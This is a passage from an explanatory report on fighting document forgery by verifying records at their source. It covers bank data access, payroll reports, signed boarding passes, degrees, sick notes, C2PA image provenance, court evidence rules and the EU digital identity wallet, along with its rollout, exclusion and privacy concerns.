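| Change in the total | Card losses down 4%, 2016–2025, and down a third relative to spending | Fraud rate almost flat, 2021–2023, after earlier rises | FCC complaints down by about half, 2018–2024 |
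| What else changed | Online shopping, passcodes and chips abroad | Online shopping | Enforcement against phone companies |

The strongest evidence is that fraud continues in channels the check doesn't cover. Australian criminals kept using copied cards at cash machines until those machines adopted the check, and fraud in France fell after banks and merchants began checking online buyers. An institution that introduces source-authenticated records should therefore set a date for refusing the old kind, because a forger can choose whichever is easier to fake while both are accepted.

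The evidence is weaker that criminals turn to enrolment, which here means opening an account in someone else's name. British losses from card accounts opened with stolen or fake documents rose from £15.6 million in 2016 to £31.8 million in 2023, but had fallen back to £16.1 million by 2025. Banks can check an applicant's credit history and limit what a new customer may spend, which may make false accounts less profitable than ghost firms.

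Insiders matter most in the phone system, if a phone company that knowingly signs scam calls counts as an insider. The card figures don't separate fraud by bank employees from other fraud. The difference may come from how many organisations can issue a valid record and how much they lose by issuing a false one. A bank that issues a card to a fraudster risks its own money, but a phone company can profit from a scammer's calls while the people who answer bear the losses.

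Even an honest issuer can't ensure that the right person presents its record. The chip in an electronic passport contains the holder's photograph and details, signed by the issuing state, so a border officer can detect a substituted photograph but still has to decide whether the real one shows the traveller. According to VisasNews, the EU's border agency, Frontex, expects smugglers to respond to the EU's new register of entries and exits by using fake documents, genuine documents obtained by fraud, and impostors with other people's documents. Signing passports more securely would help only against the fake documents.

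## Which other records could be verified at the source?

Bank statements, payslips, degrees and sick notes are good candidates, because an identifiable organisation already holds the original data. Photographs and private letters are much harder to verify this way. Most of these records lack the kind of rule e-invoicing had from the start, which makes people refuse unverified versions.

### What made e-invoicing possible?

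The e-invoicing systems, together with the experience of cards and phone calls, suggest five conditions:

- The issuers were already known. Tax authorities had a register of firms, so the system could check that a tax number existed.
- Invoices contain much the same information everywhere, so they fit a standard format.
- The law covered nearly everyone, so a customer could treat a missing e-invoice as a warning.
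- A business that accepted an unverified invoice lost money. In the steel example, the Italian builder loses a credit of 2,200.
- Issuing a false record was expensive. A Polish firm that invents an invoice can owe the VAT on it plus a penalty, whereas American phone companies earn money from the scam calls they sign.

No country has tested these conditions one at a time, so some may matter less than others. For example, coverage doesn't always need a law. British banks got shops to install chip terminals by shifting the cost of fraud onto shops that didn't have them.

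### Who gains from a false record?

VAT is an unusually difficult case because the buyer can gain from a false invoice too, as a ghost firm's customers do.

In lending, by contrast, the bank named on a forged statement gains nothing from the fraud. If the applicant borrows 20,000 and never repays it, the lender bears the loss. To copy the ghost-firm fraud, the applicant would have to bribe someone at the bank or set up a bank of their own, which is much harder than registering a company. Authentication may therefore stop a larger share of fraud in lending than in VAT.

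That is an inference from incentives, and it has exceptions. A broker who earns a commission on every loan may not want to know that a statement is false. Some issuers, such as "universities" that sell degrees, also profit from false records.

| Record | Who could confirm it | Could the issuer gain from a false one? | What confirmation leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank statement | The bank | Rarely | Hidden accounts and borrowed balances |
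| Payslip | The employer, payroll firm or tax authority | Yes, if a friend owns the company | Invented jobs |
| Expense receipt | The seller, card company or booking system | Sometimes | Private spending claimed as business |
| Degree | The university or a national register | Yes, if it sells degrees | Whether the graduate is competent |
| Sick note | The doctor, online platform or insurer | Sometimes, through fees | Whether the patient was ill |
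| Photograph | The maker of the camera or software | Rarely | Whether the scene was real |

### Bank statements and payslips

In the EU and Britain, banks must let a licensed firm read a customer's payment-account data if the customer agrees. A loan applicant chooses their bank on the lender's website, logs in with the bank itself and approves the request. The bank then sends the transactions to the licensed firm, which passes them to the lender. The applicant can't edit the data because they never handle it. This process would have prevented the use of the AI-edited statements that loan reviewers mostly accepted.

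The applicant can still mislead the lender with authentic data. Someone who earns 2,000 a month could have a friend transfer another 2,000 each month, labelled as salary, and return the money in cash. Someone else could borrow 10,000 for a week so that their savings look larger on the day of the check. An applicant can also leave out the account that shows their gambling debts.

Payroll records help expose the invented salary. British employers have to report each employee's pay to the tax authority on or before payday, which creates a record that the employee can't alter. A friend who owns a company could report a job that doesn't exist, but the company would then owe tax on the wages. If tax were 30% of an invented salary of 4,000 a month, six months of false reports would cost 7,200. Paying that much wouldn't be worthwhile to get a small loan, but it might be to get a large mortgage.

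Lenders in the EU and Britain can request bank data, but the access rules don't require them to. A forger will upload a PDF as long as the lender still accepts one. Letting applicants choose also makes the benefit of using bank data hard to measure. If applicants who share their bank data default less often, the reason may be that those with something to hide chose to upload PDFs instead. A lender could measure the benefit more reliably by randomly assigning applicants to share bank data or upload PDFs.

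Direct access also gives the lender more information than it needs. Six months of transactions can reveal a person's medicines, donations and union membership. The bank or licensed firm could instead answer a narrower question, such as whether the applicant received at least 2,500 in wages in each of the last six months.

### Expense receipts

A restaurant has little reason to run a service that confirms old receipts, but the employer can often use someone else's record of the same purchase. If employees pay with a company card, the card company reports the seller, date and total directly to the employer. If they book through the employer's travel system, the employer already has the booking.

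United Nations University's *Why Administrative Procedures Are Your New Attack Surface* suggests a cheap way for employers to check expense claims for flights. They can ask for the boarding pass file saved in Apple Wallet or Google Wallet instead of a screenshot, and check it with a scanning app. Airlines sign these files, so changing one breaks the signature. The article uses a hypothetical expense claim as its example and doesn't measure how much fraud the method prevents.

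The employer must check that the signature on the file is valid and that the signing certificate belongs to the airline, because Apple and Google issue certificates to many organisations. Even a genuine boarding pass shows only that someone checked in, since a passenger can still cancel before departure.

For a stronger check, the article recommends comparing the pass with card statements, bookings, and hotel and taxi receipts. The hotel and taxi receipts add the least assurance, since an AI model can produce a whole set of documents with matching dates and places.

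Card records cover most business spending in some countries and very little in others. They show the total for each purchase but usually not the items or the purpose.

### What is an "authentic source" in EU law?

The EU is building a general system for verifying records such as degrees and licences. Regulation 2024/1183 (European Union, 2024) defines an authentic source as a repository or system that counts as the primary source of information about a person, company or object, or that law or administrative practice recognises as authentic. A public body or private organisation can be responsible for it. For example, a population register could be the authentic source for someone's age.

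The regulation calls each such fact an attribute, and a digital statement that lets others authenticate it an electronic attestation. People keep attestations in a European Digital Identity Wallet, an app that every member state must offer. A graduate could use one as follows:

1. The graduate asks an approved company, called a qualified trust service provider, for an attestation of their degree.
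2. The company checks the degree electronically against the authentic source.
3. It signs the attestation and sends it to the graduate's wallet. A public body that runs an authentic source can also issue attestations directly.
4. An employer asks to see the degree. The wallet identifies the employer and the graduate approves the request.
5. The employer's software checks the signature and whether the issuer has revoked the attestation.

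A qualified attestation has the same legal effect as a lawfully issued paper one. If a public body issues an attestation from its own authentic source, every other member state must recognise it.

Governments must make the second step possible for a set list of attributes, but only where the authentic source is in the public sector. A bank or private payroll firm can hold an authentic source under the definition, but this duty doesn't require it to open its records. The wallet may therefore be more useful for verifying degrees than bank statements.

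Under the regulation's preamble, qualified providers should ensure "with complete certainty" that an attribute is correct. This is a much higher standard than clearance sets, since Italy's exchange system checks little more than the form of an invoice. In practice, a provider can be only as certain as its source, which may be wrong. A company register, for example, may list a victim of identity theft as the owner of a ghost firm.

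Italy is already connecting its registers to a national wallet system. Il Sole 24 Ore's *It-Wallet in the Official Gazette* (2026) reports that public administrations, public service providers and publicly controlled companies must join the system as holders of authentic sources by 3 August 2027. Organisations that receive data from the wallet won't have to verify it again. This saves work, but it also means that anyone using the data is unlikely to catch a mistake in the register.

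### Which countries had launched a wallet by December 2026?

Denmark, France and Italy had wallet apps in use by late October 2026, but none had finished the EU's notification process. The tracker *Where each country in Europe stands on EUDI Wallet adoption* counted three countries with wallets in production, eight with public pilots and 22 with closed pilots, including some outside the EU. It noted that the Danish app did not yet offer everything a European wallet must. Germany planned to launch its state wallet, d-you, on 2 January 2027.

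The legal deadline for the EU digital identity wallet is 24 December 2026. Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported in September that only three of the 27 members had delivered one and that the others would miss the deadline. In early December, Gatis Ozols, a senior official in Latvia's digital ministry, said that practically no country would meet it, according to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026). The European Commission was still working on the certification requirements.

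These accounts probably differ because they define a launch differently. A country can release an app before anyone certifies it. The EU's cybersecurity agency wrote that no wallet had been "deployed or certified" in early 2026, according to Biometric Update's *EU Commission doubtful all member states will be able launch EUDI wallets* (2026), although millions of Italians were already using theirs. The Estonian Information System Authority's *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)* says that three unnamed states had applied for official approval by May and expected to have certified wallets by the end of the year.

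Italy has the best figures on use. The wallet had over 5 million users in June 2025, according to the Department for Digital Transformation's *IT-Wallet* (2025). By July 2026 it had 12 million activations, equal to about a fifth of the population, according to *The IT-Wallet System Opens Testing to Private Companies* (2026), a press release from IPZS, the state printing works. Around the time of the ten-millionth activation, users could load only a driving licence, a health card and a disability card. Il Sole 24 Ore reports plans for more than 200 kinds of document, including educational ones.

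The number of activations doesn't show how often people use the wallet or whether forgery has declined. The number of organisations that accept the wallet will matter as much. *EUDI-Wallet-Pflicht 2027* (APA-OTS, 2026), a press release from the Austrian company sproof, says that EU law will require companies to accept the wallet from 2027. This requirement is closer to the chip card than to clearance, because companies will have to accept the new record but may go on accepting the old one.

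### Degrees and medical records

Degrees meet most of the conditions. A country has a limited number of universities, and a degree consists of a few facts that rarely change. Employers can already check many degrees without a wallet, through services such as the National Student Clearinghouse in the United States and Hedd in Britain. The employer submits the graduate's details, and the service checks them against the university's records.

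Many employers have little reason to check degrees at the source. A hospital that hires an unqualified surgeon puts patients in danger, but an office that hires a salesperson with a forged history degree may never notice. Employers also need a list of recognised universities, because a business that sells worthless degrees can sign them just as securely as a real university can.

Germany has gone further with sick notes. Since 2023, when an employee has statutory health insurance, the employer has retrieved the note electronically from the insurer, which receives it from the doctor, so the employee doesn't hand over a document they could have altered. By contrast, most PDF certificates from French online platforms lack a signature.

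Digitally signing certificates would help, but the employer's software has to check the signatures properly. El Jakani and colleagues cite attacks that change what a PDF displays without invalidating its signature. Relying on a QR code is also risky. In one type of forgery they tested, the code led to a different web domain, where a real forger could put up a page confirming the false certificate.

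A doctor who sees a patient for five minutes by video may certify an illness that the patient made up. A source check can't detect this, but an insurer with all the sick notes can notice a doctor who signs an unusual number of them.

The source of a medical image matters because even experts can misjudge whether the image is real. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment in which 17 radiologists read 264 X-rays, half of them synthetic. Before learning the study's true purpose, 41% of the radiologists spontaneously identified the ChatGPT-4o images as AI-generated. Once they knew that some images were synthetic, their average accuracy on that set was 75%, compared with about 50% for guessing. Wu and colleagues recommend tying each scan to an authenticated machine and to the hospital's image archive. A hospital can do this for its own scans, but a file that a patient brings from abroad needs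 confirmation from the clinic that made it.

### Photographs

C2PA, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, applies digital signatures to images and other media. A camera or editing program attaches a manifest, which is a signed list of statements about how it created or changed the file. If someone alters the file without recording the change, the signature no longer matches the file.

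The standard meets the first two conditions fairly well, since the main issuers are makers of cameras and software and they share a format. Coverage is the main difficulty. Wu and colleagues explain that a picture can lose its manifest when a platform re-encodes it or when someone converts the file or takes a screenshot. Honest people do these things every day, so a newspaper that rejected every photograph without a manifest would lose much of its genuine material.

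A manifest also can't prove that an event happened as presented. A photographer can stage a fight, give an old picture a false caption, or point a signing camera at a screen showing an AI-generated image. Unless the camera detects the screen, it will sign the resulting photograph like any other.

Some companies instead mark what their AI models produce. OpenAI adds C2PA manifests and an invisible watermark to supported images, and Google uses the same watermark. Binding EU rules on transparency for AI-generated content took effect on 2 August 2026. The marks sometimes work. Wu and colleagues report that Google's detector helped to expose a hoax photograph of a senator in hospital. But a missing mark doesn't show whether an image is AI-generated, because the image may come from a camera or from a model that adds no watermark, or it may be a copy that lost its watermark.

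The share of genuine news pictures that still have a valid manifest when readers see them would therefore be a better measure of success than the number of images marked when they leave a program.

### Court evidence

Courts can use source checks for institutional records without changing much. American courts already treat certain public documents as self-authenticating, and a 2017 amendment to Rule 902 extended this to some electronic records. A qualified person can certify that a system produces accurate results, or that a copy has the same digest as the original data, and doesn't always have to testify in person. The other side can still dispute the contents.

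A European Union regulation has similar provisions. Under it, a court can't reject an archived electronic document merely because it is electronic. If a qualified archiving service kept the document, the court must also presume that its origin and integrity are sound for the time the service held it. Anyone who claims the archive altered the document therefore has to produce evidence.

Unlike a tax office, a court can't simply refuse unverified material. A rule that admitted only signed records would exclude a victim's photograph of their injuries and the threatening note that came through their door. Judges can reasonably ask why a party offers a screenshot of a bank balance when the bank could supply the record, but they have to judge the note by other means.

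In litigation, unlike in most other settings, the opposing party usually loses if the court accepts a forgery, so it has a strong reason to look for one. Wu and colleagues point out that people may also dismiss genuine evidence as AI-generated. A record from an independent source can settle either kind of dispute.

### What about records that nobody can confirm?

Small issuers are the first hard case, because a window cleaner or private landlord has no server that answers queries. Peru gave small firms a free invoicing website, and the EU wallet could do something similar for signatures. It must let individuals make legally recognised electronic signatures free of charge, so a tenant could ask the landlord to sign a rent receipt on a phone. However, governments may limit free signatures to non-professional use, so the window cleaner might have to pay.

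Authentic foreign records can be hard to check. EU members must recognise each other's public attestations, but an employer in Madrid may have no way to query a university outside the EU. The traditional solution is the apostille, a certificate one country issues to confirm the signature or seal on a public document for use in another. Some countries keep an online register of their apostilles. An apostille doesn't certify the document's contents, so an embassy or specialist may still have to contact the issuer.

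The EU's archiving rules also cover scans of paper documents, but the legal presumption starts only when the archive receives the file. If someone forged a diploma in 1985 and an archive scans it in 2027, the archive will preserve a forgery. The university can check the diploma against its old registers before issuing a digital attestation. But if a war or fire has destroyed the registers, the diploma itself may be the best evidence left, and an examiner has to study the paper and ink.

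Private letters usually have no issuer except the writer, who may be dead or have good reason to deny writing them. If the letter was an email, the recipient's provider may be able to confirm when it arrived and from which account. A paper letter can be checked against the writer's handwriting, the surrounding correspondence and the memory of anyone who saw it at the time.

Witnesses' photographs are the hardest records to verify because they can matter so much and can come from anyone. A journalist can ask for the original file, compare the scene with maps and weather records, and look for people who were there. More pictures of the same event help only if different people took them independently. Wu and colleagues warn that image models can keep the same faces and objects across a series, so fake pictures can also match one another.

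### Does source checking exclude people without digital access?

Verification at the source can exclude people if an institution treats a smartphone app as the only way to prove something. People don't always use the technology available to them. According to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, Romania has two official electronic identity systems but ranks last in the EU in using them. Even in Italy, most people have not activated the digital wallet.

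The EU regulation makes the wallet voluntary and free for individuals. Public and private services may not disadvantage people who don't have one, and people must still be able to identify themselves in other ways.

This protection conflicts only partly with the lesson from magnetic stripes, that forgers exploit whichever old method survives, because a person can use paper while the relying party still checks the source. India's paper invoices carry a signed code that anyone can scan. A bank clerk could look up a customer's degree in a register after the customer signs a consent form at the counter. An institution needs to stop accepting paper that it can't check and provide enough staff for people who need help.

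Some people will still have no record anywhere, such as refugees whose home country never registered their birth. A strict rule would count the missing record against them. Institutions need a slower route for these people, with interviews, witnesses and an official who can make an exception. Forgers will try this route too, so it makes sense to reserve it for cases where no source exists or the source won't answer.

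### Do issuers gain too much power?

A person with a paper diploma can show it to anyone, even if the university dislikes them. If every employer checks with the university instead, the university can refuse to confirm the degree because the graduate owes fees. Similarly, a former employer can refuse to confirm that a whistle-blower worked there, and a government could cancel the documents of an opponent who has fled abroad.

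Under EU law, nobody can restore a qualified attestation once its issuer has revoked it. This prevents confusion over whether a document was valid on a given day, but someone who loses a licence through a clerical error will need a new attestation and may lose work in the meantime. A fair system would require issuers to answer queries, give reasons for revocations and correct mistakes quickly, and would allow appeals to someone outside the organisation.

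This power also depends on the choice of technology. If the only proof is an entry in a register, the operator can delete or change it and leave the holder with no evidence. A graduate who keeps a signed copy of a degree can prove that the university issued it, even if the university later denies it. Records that people need throughout their lives should therefore have both a signature to prove they were issued and a register entry to show their current status.

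Checking records at the source could also let the state track people. If a pharmacy, a bar and a clinic all ask the state to confirm someone's age, the state learns where that person goes. The EU regulation forbids this design. Wallets must not give issuers information about where people use their attestations, and the technical framework must not let anyone link a person's transactions without that person's explicit permission. Organisations that want to use the wallet must register what data they will request and may not ask for more.

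Wallets must also support selective disclosure, which means showing one fact without the others. One common method uses the digests described earlier:

1. The issuer pairs each fact, such as the name, the address and "over 18", with its own long random number and computes a digest of each pair.
2. It signs the list of digests and gives everything to the holder.
3. At the bar, the holder's wallet sends the signed list, but reveals only "over 18" and its random number.
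4. The bar's software computes the digest of that pair, finds it in the list and checks the issuer's signature.

The random numbers prevent the bar from working out the name or address. However, the signed list is the same at every visit, so two bars that compare their data can recognise the same customer. The issuer can reduce this risk by providing many versions of the list, each with fresh random numbers and used only once. If it keeps copies, it can still identify the customer with a bar's help. More advanced cryptography can prove the same fact without revealing the signature.

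Checking whether a document has been revoked can also leak information, because the issuer learns which document someone is checking. The issuer can avoid this by publishing one status list for, say, 100,000 documents, which the verifier downloads in full.

Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026) reports that digital rights groups doubt the safeguards will be ready in time and warn that the wallets could make Europeans easier to track. The certification rules were still unfinished in December 2026, so nobody could yet check the final wallets against the regulation's promises.
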